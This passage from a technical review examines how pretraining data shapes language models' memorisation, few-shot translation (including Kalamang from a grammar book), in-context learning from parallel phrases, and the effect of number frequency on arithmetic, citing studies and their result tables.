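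Some passages need much less repetition to be memorised. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined versions of Pythia models saved at different points in training. They compared 32 memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data, 32 that occur five times or fewer, and two control groups of passages that the final model had not memorised. In a model with a billion weights, the loss on the frequent passages diverged from the loss on the controls after about 256 updates, and the loss on the rare ones did so after about 1,000, both within the first 1% of training.

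Eichin and colleagues suggest that only some passages need repeating because later training text tends to push the weights away from the frequent passages, so the model forgets them unless they appear again. Later text has little effect on the rare passages.

They also tracked the model's score on BLiMP, the test of grammar, which first levelled off after about 10,000 updates. By then the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost twice the rate for the controls. So Pythia learned grammar and memorised passages over the same period, rather than starting to memorise only when it had nothing more general to learn. This does not show that either helped the other. The study covers only 128 passages, and some of its labels are uncertain, because 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised failed the same memorisation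 test when Eichin and colleagues repeated it.

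## Few-shot translation, with and without the language in the training data

A few demonstrations are too short to teach a language, so a base model that translates well after seeing them must have learned both languages in pretraining, as Brown and colleagues concluded for GPT-3. It is less clear how the model connected the two. It may have learned from millions of sentences that appeared next to their translations in the training data, much as a purpose-built translation program does, or it may have learned each language separately and matched them by meaning.

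Researchers have tested what pretraining contributes to few-shot translation by removing translations from the training data, and by choosing a language that the training data lack. Most score translations automatically by their overlap with a reference translation, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU counts shared runs of words, chrF counts shared runs of characters, and chrF++ also counts short runs of words. These scores can be used to rank models on the same test, but a score of 30 may mean different things on different tests.

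### Translations in PaLM's training data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, the Google model tested earlier on invented words. Nobody had deliberately added translation examples to that text. The researchers split the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and used a program to label the language of every token. They counted a piece as bilingual if it contained a continuous stretch of English and another in one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual.

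Most of these pieces did not contain translations. In a sample of 100 English–French pieces, 55% contained things like book titles cited in French, people switching languages in conversation, or unrelated texts on the same web page. About 20% contained translations, and another 20% had looser matches such as summaries. The rest were detection errors.

The researchers found individual sentence pairs using a network that gives sentences similar embeddings if they mean the same thing, whatever their language. Within each bilingual piece, they matched every sentence in the less common language to its nearest neighbour in the other and kept the pairs that were close enough. This produced more than 30 million pairs, with thousands for even the rarest of the 44 languages. Only 0.34% of all the pieces contained a pair. The share of pieces containing translations must be higher, because the method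 cannot find translated words or phrases inside a sentence.

The pairs were good enough to train a conventional translation program. One trained only on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation collection.

A few of the pairs also had labels such as "French:" before the sentence, the format researchers commonly use in translation prompts. Briakou and colleagues counted about 1,500 of these labels, and about 4,300 when they included other forms, such as labels in the language itself ("Français:"). Most of the translations followed no fixed pattern. PaLM's pretraining data therefore included translations in the form of a prompt, but only a few. Briakou and colleagues tested how much the labels mattered by asking the full model to translate from English into the other languages.

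| Prompt | chrF | Output in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| English labels ("French:"), no demonstrations | 31.1 | 69.1% |
| Native labels ("Français:"), no demonstrations | 45.0 | 97.2% |
| English labels, five demonstrations | 50.3 | 99.9% |
| Native labels, five demonstrations | 50.3 | 99.9% |

Five demonstrations raised the score by 19 points, but changing only the labels raised it by 14, mainly because PaLM then wrote in the right language. So the demonstrations probably helped mostly by showing PaLM which language to write, which is close to pure task recognition.

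### Training without the translations

Retraining PaLM without the translations would have cost too much, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions with one billion and eight billion parameters. They divided the training text into four groups: English (84.4%), other languages (14.1%), bilingual text without translations (1.0%), and text containing translation pairs (0.5%). They removed the translation pairs first, then the other bilingual text, and finally everything that was not English. Each time, they replaced what they removed with more text from a remaining group, so every model trained on the same amount, about 105 billion tokens.

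The table shows average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Training text | 1 billion weights, no demonstrations | 1 billion, five demonstrations | 8 billion, no demonstrations | 8 billion, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translation pairs | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
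| English only | 1.1 | – | 17.3 | – |

(In the paper, the five-shot scores for the English-only models are identical to those in the row above for every group of languages, which looks like a copying error.)

Removing the pairs cut the smaller model's score by more than half without demonstrations and by 40% with five. The larger model's score fell by only about 8% and 10%, respectively. Demonstrations did not make up for the missing pairs at either size.

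Briakou and colleagues point out that the eight-billion-weight models were probably undertrained, because a network with eight times as many weights needs more text to train fully. Using the same amount of text was still reasonable, because it means that only size differs between the models. But it leaves open how much a fully trained model of that size would depend on the pairs. With more text it would see more of them, and it might also get better at learning from weaker evidence.

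Translating out of English depends much more on ordinary text in the other language. With five demonstrations, the larger model scored 47.7 chrF for the same four languages. Removing the translation pairs from the training data lowered the score by 3 points, removing the other bilingual text lowered it by 4 more, and removing the rest of the non-English text lowered it by another 15.

The English-only model's score of 17.3 is surprising, but the model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. These share many words with English, and some foreign text probably got past the language filter. The ablation removed most, but not all, of each kind of text.

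### Words and sentences

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what the translations add. The researchers trained models with 1.35 billion weights, each on English and one of French, German or Spanish. Bilingual documents made up about 2% of the text. When the researchers removed them, the average BLEU score with five demonstrations fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the translated documents, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Putting back only the documents that mix languages without translating, which are five times as common as the translated ones, raised it to 12.4.

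Even with demonstrations, the models trained without bilingual documents did not reliably write in the right language. Of 1,000 attempts to translate from English into German, only 43.6% came out in German, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on everything. Most of the rest were in English. The translations that were in German were also much worse, at 7.7 BLEU against 17.4, usually because they kept the gist but lost the detail. One left out "immediately" from "The students should receive a grant immediately", and another turned a man's "kids" into his "Familie" (family).

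Measurements inside the networks help to explain this. Shao and colleagues took pairs of translated sentences and checked whether each sentence's internal representation was closest to that of its translation. In a middle layer, this was true for 93.7% of sentences in the full model and 92.5% in the model trained without bilingual documents. For single words, the figures were 68.7% and 55.1%. So a model can learn to represent whole sentences by meaning, across languages, without seeing translations. It mostly learns from translations which words correspond to each other. This fits the study's other results, in which removing the bilingual documents hardly affected reasoning tests and had only a small effect on answering questions across languages.

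These models were small, and all four languages use the Latin alphabet. Removing every translation from web text is also hard. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model trained on nine languages, whose training data contained small amounts of translation even though none was added on purpose.

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) offers another sign that translation uses general abilities. The researchers identified which attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, mattered most for translation and switched them off. Translation got worse in all eight target languages, by roughly twice as much as when they switched off random heads. The models also got worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions, neither of which involves translating.

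### Indonesian and Chinese

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, looked word by word at the effect of translations in the training data. They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on 167 billion tokens, of which 82% were English, 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese. They then searched the training data for each Indonesian and Chinese word in two translation tests. They counted a word as having a bilingual signal if it appeared at least once within the same 2,048 tokens as its translation.

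In both languages, the model correctly translated words that had a bilingual signal more often than words that had none. Qorib and colleagues compared the two groups at similar word frequencies, so the difference is not just because common words are easier. But the model could barely translate, which weakens this evidence. Its BLEU scores were between 0.8 and 2.6, and a word counted as correct if its translation appeared anywhere in the output.

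The same researchers then replaced about 4.5 billion tokens of the training text with either translated sentence pairs or the same amount of other text. These are the BLEU scores with five demonstrations.

| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Indonesian and Chinese only | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
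| Pairs, with the two halves separated | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Pairs, spread through training | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| Pairs, at the end of training | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

The third and fourth rows make the most useful comparison. Both models trained on the same sentences for the same length of time, but one model's data placed each sentence next to its translation and the other's placed it next to a random sentence. Separating the translations removed most of the benefit. A model of this size therefore does not learn which sentences correspond without seeing them paired, or at least not from this much text.

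The timing of the pairs also matters. When they came at the start of training, the model learned to translate but lost the ability completely once they ran out.

The most revealing result came from adding pairs in one direction only. A model that saw English sentences followed by Indonesian ones scored 44.3 on that task with five demonstrations, but only 0.1 in the other direction, worse than the model that saw no pairs. It wrote nonsense even though every pair contains the information needed for both directions and the demonstrations clearly showed which way to translate. Since these pairs came at the very end of training, the model may have become so specialised that it could do nothing else. Whether or not this is the cause, the demonstrations could not bring out an ability that training had not already put in a usable form.

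### Kalamang

All these models were trained on at least some text in both languages. Kalamang, by contrast, is "essentially absent from pre-training corpora", according to the newsletter article *true zero shot mt*. About 130 people speak it, mostly on the Karas Islands in eastern Indonesia, but the linguist Eline Visser published a long grammar book on it in 2022.

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the book to build a benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives the book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences, then translates 50 short test sentences in each direction (*Cartridges*, 2025). *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that the early models scored 45.8 chrF from English into Kalamang, using extracts because the full book did not fit in their prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take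 in the whole book, later scored 59.1.

The human comparison is a person who did not speak Kalamang and learned from the same materials. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* describes Gemini's score as better than the person's, but Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) report in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that models in both studies fell short of the person. The comparison is also not very reliable, because the person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them and, in the Gemini study, rated both the model's translations and their own.

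### Example sentences and explanations

A grammar book contains grammar explanations and translated example sentences, and a model could learn from either. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study combined the two sets of test sentences into one of 100. The scores are chrF++.

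| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,579 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples from the book | 18,309 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,270 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five example sentences per word of the source | 852 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| All example sentences, a word list and 400 more pairs | 29,407 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

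For translation into English, the book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book, although they make up less than a fifth of it. The explanations alone did much worse. For translation into Kalamang, a short prompt of example sentences, chosen because they contained words similar to those in the source sentence, worked better than the whole book. This is close to ordinary few-shot prompting, except that a program picks new examples for each source sentence.

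Prompting with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than prompting with only its examples for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues argue that the gain came from the extra vocabulary. The explanations include many Kalamang words, so the whole book contains 45.7% of the different words in the reference translations, compared with 41.4% for the examples alone. Across 17 prompts, this coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. The researchers found no sign that the explanations added anything beyond the words in them.

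That conclusion is reasonable for this model but may not hold for others. Only four of the 17 prompts included the explanations, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit from them. Visser wrote the book for linguists, and a textbook for learners might help more. Aycock and colleagues did find that adding a summary of the language's grammatical features to the examples helped Gemini distinguish a correct Kalamang sentence from a scrambled version. That task depends on grammar, whereas translation also requires the right words.

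The outputs show what comes from pretraining more clearly than the scores do. Without any materials, Gemini translated a sentence meaning "He has a kidney-disease" as "You are very kind". It translated a question about which of two fibre boats belonged to Dian's grandfather as "The fiber is wet, is it Dian's fault? It's broken." Both outputs are fluent English but share little with the source beyond a name and a borrowed word. With the book's examples, its translation had the right question about the boats and the right answer, the red one. In this direction, the English comes from pretraining and nearly all of the meaning comes from the prompt. The unrelated outputs still scored about 12 because any two English texts share many short runs of letters, so a score of 12 means almost no translation.

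Pretraining can also interfere with translation. Gemini translated "Camat" as "District Officer", its meaning in Indonesian, but the reference translation treats it as a person's name.

To translate English into Kalamang, Gemini has to learn Kalamang from the prompt. Its scores of 30 to 40 suggest that it learned some of the language from fewer than 100,000 tokens, probably helped by the other languages it already knew. But these scores are well below those it achieved on the same sentences in Dutch, German, French and Spanish, and no Kalamang speaker checked the output.

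The test sentences have been online since 2020, so Gemini could have seen them in training. It scored so low without any materials that any exposure probably made little difference.

Aycock and colleagues repeated the comparison with Nepali, a language with far more text online. Without any materials, Gemini scored 42.5 into Nepali and 65.2 into English. With the examples from a Nepali grammar book, it scored 42.5 and 64.9. The same kind of material had nearly tripled its score into Kalamang, but it did not help with a language Gemini could already translate. Results for Guarani, a language of Paraguay, were similar, and a prompt containing only the explanations lowered the scores by about seven points. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that excerpts from grammar books did little for Manchu either, although they helped with some sentences.

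### Models from 2025 and 2026

Without reference materials, newer models translate Kalamang no better than older ones did. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models this way on 500 Kalamang sentences from the grammar book. Translating into English, GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 chrF++, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 11.3, about the score that unrelated English text gets.

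They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash relevant sections of a grammar book, for Kalamang and two other languages.

| Language | No materials | Sections of a grammar book |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 11.3 | 27.8 |
| Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Mandan, a Native American language | 10.5 | 11.2 |

Pretraining probably helped a good deal with Tuatschin, since the training data are likely to include other varieties of Romansh. Mandan is as unfamiliar to the model as Kalamang, but the book hardly helped with it. Mandan words contain many more grammatical parts, which may make them harder to look up. The test sentences came from the same books as the sections, so similar sentences in the prompt may have raised the Kalamang score.

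*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) includes a rare test on a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each prompt contained dictionary entries for the words in the sentence, a few similar sentences with their translations, and grammar passages. The model scored 25.6 chrF from English into Kalamang with these materials and 14.7 without them. Pretraining alone had therefore given it some ability to use a dictionary and examples for a language it did not know.

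The researchers next trained the model on other languages, rewarding it for translations close to the reference. It never trained on Kalamang, but its Kalamang score rose to 34.6. They also trained separate models, each with one kind of material left out of both training and the test.

| Materials in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar passages | 33.2 | 38.2 |
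| No example sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

This agrees with Aycock and colleagues' finding that grammar passages add little, using different models and a different way of choosing the material. Without materials, the output was again fluent but wrong. For example, a sentence about a man who wanted to bathe but felt cold became "Rustam sees and hears the sound". With all the materials, the trained model wrote that Rustam wanted to wash and felt cold.

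Further training can also make a model worse at using its prompt. Šnajdr and colleagues trained another copy of the model to reproduce the reference translations exactly, instead of rewarding it for coming close. This copy did better on the languages it had trained on, but on four unrelated languages other than Kalamang it did worse than the base model given the same materials. From English into Dinka, for example, it scored 5.1 and the base model scored 16.1.

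Petty and colleagues are more optimistic about grammar descriptions. They made up pairs of languages, including every word, with one grammar describing both languages in a pair. One rule might put the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other, while another pairs a word with its translation. A program uses the rules to generate a sentence and its translation together, so the researchers could check whether a model's answer was exactly right. The models received the grammar and one sentence to translate.

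GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, OpenAI models from 2025, were almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language might need, and it also dropped for sentences longer than about 20 words. So models can follow a description of a language that was not in their training data, which Petty and colleagues present as evidence against Aycock and colleagues. The two findings conflict less than that suggests, because these grammars contain every word the model needs and state each rule exactly, unlike a linguist's prose, and the models fail more often as the grammars approach the size of a real language's.

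Pretraining affected translation into these invented languages unevenly. GPT-5 translated equally well when the target language put the object first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages, so patterns from pretraining did not override the rule in the prompt. But it did worse when the target language used the Cyrillic alphabet instead of the Latin one, worse again with Hebrew letters, and very badly with Hebrew letters and vowel marks, which are rarer in written text. It also had difficulty adding verb endings that the source language lacked.

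Overlap scores, including chrF++, made the translations look much better than exact matching did, which suggests that the Kalamang scores also overstate translation quality. The models' most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, making up a new word, and leaving a word untranslated.

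## Which features of the training text few-shot ability depends on

With a dictionary and a few example sentences in the prompt, the base model Qwen3-4B-Base could partly translate Kalamang, a language it hardly knew. Using such a prompt is a separate skill from knowing English or Kalamang. The model must have learned it by predicting the next token of ordinary text, although ordinary text seldom looks like a few-shot prompt.

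Few-shot ability could depend on the form of the training text, on the frequency of its content, or on both. Suppose a prompt gives two worked multiplications and then asks for 24 times 18. The model has to continue the pattern of the examples, which it could learn to do from text on any subject that repeats its own patterns. It also has to multiply 24 by 18, and its accuracy may depend on how often the number 24 appeared in pretraining.

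### Parallel phrases

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of few-shot ability in the form of the training text. They noticed that a single passage often contains two phrases built on a similar template, and they call such a pair a parallel structure. For example, a report on newborns in Gaza mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases name a death rate and end in a year, so the first helps predict how the second will end, much as a demonstration in a prompt helps predict what the next answer should look like.

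To find such pairs automatically, Chen and colleagues relied on the idea that practice on one example of a task should help with another example of the same task. For the Gaza report, the method works like this:

1. Take the smallest GPT-2 model and record the probability it gives to "2013" after "Infant mortality in".
2. Update its weights once, so that "2015" becomes more likely after the text leading up to it.
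3. Record the probability of "2013" again.

The strength of the pair is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

strength = log p_after(2013 | Infant mortality in) − log p_before(2013 | Infant mortality in)

The strength is log 2, or about 0.69, if the update doubles the probability, and 0 if it makes no difference. Testing every pair this way would take too long, so Chen and colleagues updated the model on 128 earlier phrases at a time. On 10,000 passages, the shortcut's scores correlated at 0.71 with those of the exact method.

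The researchers then corrupted the strongest pairs by replacing the last token of the second phrase with a random one from the vocabulary. The report might now contain "Infant mortality in violin was 22.4 per 1000 live births". As a control, they made the same number of random replacements at randomly chosen places in another copy of the text. They continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the clean text and on each corrupted version, then tested the resulting models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the input, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in percentage points above chance for the three larger models.

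| Model size (weights) | Clean text | Random tokens corrupted | Parallel phrases corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Averaged over all four model sizes, corrupting parallel phrases removed 51.1% of above-chance accuracy, compared with 1.5% for corrupting random tokens. The two largest models lost less than this average, 37% and 38%, so the smallest, with 117 million weights, must have lost about three-quarters.

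The corruption damaged the models' use of demonstrations, not their ability to do the tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained them further on 128 examples of each task, instead of putting examples in the prompt, the two kinds of corrupted model scored within half a point of each other at every model size.

Exact repetition, one kind of parallel structure, does not account for the whole effect. When the researchers corrupted only the pairs of phrases that did not end in the same two tokens, the models still lost 37.9% of their few-shot accuracy. They even lost 81.8% of their accuracy at copying, although every repeated phrase was intact. Corrupting tokens that distant earlier text helps to predict, but that belong to no parallel structure, reduced few-shot accuracy by 17.5%, so part of the damage may come from teaching a model that earlier text is generally unreliable for predicting what follows.

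The main weakness of the experiment is that all the models could already use demonstrations before it began, because Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to train new ones from scratch. They instead trained the models further on text that had a random token wherever the pattern called for a fitting one. They chose this method to make the models unlearn what they had learned earlier, and it pushed them away from following patterns. The results therefore show that text whose patterns keep breaking can undo few-shot ability. A new model trained on text without parallel phrases might still develop the ability from other features of the text.

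### Training from scratch without credit for copying

A later study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), did train models from scratch, though it dealt only with repetition. The researchers trained two models with a billion weights each on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. They trained one normally. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. If a novel mentions "the Dursleys" twice, the second model still reads the name both times, but training does not adjust its weights to predict the repeated part.

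The change badly damaged the model's ability to copy. Early in training, the ordinary model continued a repeated string of random tokens 93.7% of the time, while the altered model did so only 13.3% of the time. A third model, which ignored the same number of tokens but chosen at random, did so 93.5% of the time.

Şahin and colleagues then gave the models five demonstrations each of 34 tasks that call for an answer from outside the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should write "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of the tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in a demonstration. Without demonstrations that shared the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. On three tasks involving whole sentences, excluding those demonstrations cut the ordinary model's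 score from 39.2% to 4.7%, which suggests that it had been copying labels from the prompt.

So a model can learn to use demonstrations without being trained to copy. This fits the finding that parallel phrases matter even when they repeat nothing. The altered model still had to predict "2013" in the Gaza report, because the pair "in 2013" had not occurred before. Şahin and colleagues therefore leave open whether a new model needs such parallel phrases. Their main comparison also uses only one training run of each kind, and both models were weak.

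Copying depends on repetition in the training text. Networks copy with the help of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models on a billion tokens each and varied how many of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. The heads were stronger when more passages contained one, and none formed at 30% of passages. In experiments with artificial text, the heads also depended on how reliably the same token followed when the first token of a pair came up again.

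A model may not need language to learn from examples in a prompt. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), small models trained on program-generated sequences learned to infer relations from the context, such as the maximum, minimum or sum of some numbers. The kind of sequence mattered a great deal. Models trained on strings from a fixed artificial grammar became good at recalling associations but did poorly on the other tests, and models trained on the output of random programs showed little in-context learning. These tests did not involve writing sentences, which requires knowing a language as well as being able to follow examples.

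### How often a number occurs

Evidence on the frequency of content comes mainly from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number up to 50, and to convert units of time. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, GPT-J's training text, and ranked the questions by the frequency of their terms. They then subtracted the model's accuracy on the least frequent tenth from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

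| Task | Demonstrations | Overall accuracy | Gap between top and bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4% | 82.7 points |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0% | 0.0 points |

Arithmetic questions are ranked by how often the first number occurs, and conversion questions by how often the number and the unit occur within five words of each other. A gap of 77.6 points in multiplication means that GPT-J answered at least 77.6% of questions correctly for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. It also scored more than 20 points higher on multiples of 24 than on multiples of 23. Even the numbers ranked as rare occur millions of times in the Pile.

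Demonstrations helped mostly with common numbers. Without any, GPT-J got 5.4% of multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 18.0 points. Two demonstrations raised accuracy by about 30 points and widened the gap by about 60. Razeghi and colleagues take this as a sign that demonstrations direct the model to patterns it met in pretraining. Some of the widening is inevitable, because a model that gets almost everything wrong cannot have a large gap. A model that gets almost everything right cannot have one either. For example, GPT-J made no mistakes when converting decades to years, which only takes adding a zero.

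The researchers also replaced the word "times" or "plus" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to work out the operation from the demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, it got 11.0% of the multiplications and 26.2% of the additions right. For both operations, its accuracy was still close to 40 points higher on familiar numbers than on unfamiliar ones.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. They counted frequencies but did not vary them, and common numbers differ from rare ones in other ways. Small and round numbers are more common, but they are also easier to calculate with. For example, it is easier to multiply by 20 than by 87. The conversion results are also noisy, because each of those tasks had at most 100 questions, so a tenth of a task is at most ten questions.

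*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) partly separated the effect of a number's frequency from that of its size by asking GPT-4 to count the items in lists of up to 100. Accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than its size, and GPT-4 did much better when the answer was 100 than when it was 83. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, but 100 is also a round number, which may have helped regardless of its frequency.

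The effect of frequency also seems to fade with larger models. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no strong link between token frequency and the errors GPT-3.5 made when adding long numbers. When GPT-3.5 was wrong by one in the last digit of a token, it had chosen the most frequent candidate token in only 24 of 77 cases. The frequencies were only estimates, based on the order of tokens in the vocabulary.

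In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of error in models from 2025. They asked the models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits, with no demonstrations. Most mistakes came from misaligning the numbers by a few places or from carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10. These two faults explain 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold three digits each. A given 40-digit number almost certainly never occurs in the training data, so a model that adds two of them correctly must be following some procedure, and these mistakes look like slips in carrying it out. But the study did not measure how often numbers occur in the training data, and its sums were much longer than those given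 to GPT-J.

Frequency may act through the way a model represents a number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) read numbers' values from their embeddings in several open models with almost perfect accuracy. The models made more mistakes in elementary arithmetic where the embeddings were less precise, and correcting the embeddings reduced the errors. If rare numbers tend to have less precise embeddings, that would explain part of GPT-J's gap. Frequency is also related to how models represent facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a single linear formula inside a network maps a country to its largest city, or a company to its chief executive. That measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occur together in the training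 data, and less strongly with how often each occurs by itself.

Apart from the corrected embeddings, this evidence is also correlational. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies and trained new models. The models had to pick the larger of two things, such as France or Brazil. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but France comes up three times as often in their training data. The models had 163 million weights, too few to learn the comparison from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in a small share of sentences that state the right answer for pairs of countries.

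The models at first tended to name whichever country they had seen more often, then whichever stood in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one. When Chan and colleagues chose the training passages and the added sentences so that every country came up about equally often, the first phase almost disappeared and the models learned to compare sizes sooner. The frequency of the names caused the early errors here, though choosing different passages also changed the subjects the models read about.

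The same phases appear in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text. In the first saved version of the 32-billion-weight model, the more common name best predicted the model's answer in 15 of 18 variants of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong. The models with 13 and 32 billion weights eventually learned to compare the areas of countries, but the two smaller ones never did. Chan and colleagues did not alter the data at this scale. Their questions also had no demonstrations, so the experiment is evidence about the knowledge a few-shot prompt would draw on, but not direct evidence about how models use the prompt.

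### Theories of the training mixture

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that few-shot ability follows predictably from next-token training, because a model that predicts varied text well must use the context to work out what sort of text it is reading. On their account, how well a model does on a task in the prompt depends mathematically on the whole set of tasks it was trained on.

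Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, a paper first posted in 2025, ask what shape that set should have. They treat pretraining as a long series of tasks drawn from a distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, unusual tasks come up fairly often. In a light-tailed one, almost all the tasks resemble the common ones. For an ideal predictor, the error in identifying a task from T examples has a ceiling whose main term is

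constant × log(1/π) / T

where π stands for how common the task was in training. By this formula, a task that made up one in a million training tasks needs about twice as many examples as one that made up one in a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Heavy tails make unusual tasks less rare and so easier to identify. The price is that a model needs more training tasks before it generalises reliably. In tests where the task was to fit a line to noisy data, heavy tails helped with unfamiliar tasks when the supply of training tasks was unlimited, and the advantage disappeared when it was small.

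This complicates Chan and colleagues' suggestion that developers could make learning more efficient by evening out how often names occur in the training data. The two results do not conflict, because one concerns names and the other concerns tasks, but evening out how often material occurs could help with one and hurt the other.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) studied how closely training tasks should match test tasks in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. They derived an exact formula for the error of a very simple network, and their measure of the mismatch also predicted the ranking of a small Transformer's errors almost perfectly. When a model sees few distinct tasks in training, it can do better if training concentrates on the most important kinds of variation than if it uses the same mix of tasks as the test, since the model learns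 those kinds well and the rest only weakly.

Both theories were tested on numerical problems, where the researchers knew exactly which tasks were in the training data. Ordinary text has no list of the tasks it contains. Chen and colleagues tried to identify some of them by finding parallel phrases and treating each pair as two examples of a small task, but a task like "name a death rate and then a year" is very different from the numerical problems.

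## Prompt examples that contradict what pretraining taught

In most few-shot prompts, the demonstrations and the training data favour the same answer, so it is hard to tell which of them the model is relying on. Researchers can separate the two by reversing the labels in the demonstrations:

```
Review: a great movie
Label: negative
Review: terrible film
Label: positive
Review: a smile on your face
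Label:
```

The last review sounds like praise, so a model that relies on the ordinary meanings of the words will answer "positive", while one that follows the demonstrations will answer "negative". Researchers often keep the true labels for scoring, so a model that follows the prompt gets a low score. A model that scores 80% with ordinary demonstrations would score 20% if it reversed every answer. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because the model may be guessing or may be following the prompt about half the time.

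The tests by Pan and colleagues, which separated recognising a task from learning one, did not create this conflict. Their random labels contained no rule to follow, and the digits they used as labels had little meaning of their own. (They did find that models linked "0" with negative reviews, and cancelled this out by shuffling the digits for every prompt.)

### Model size

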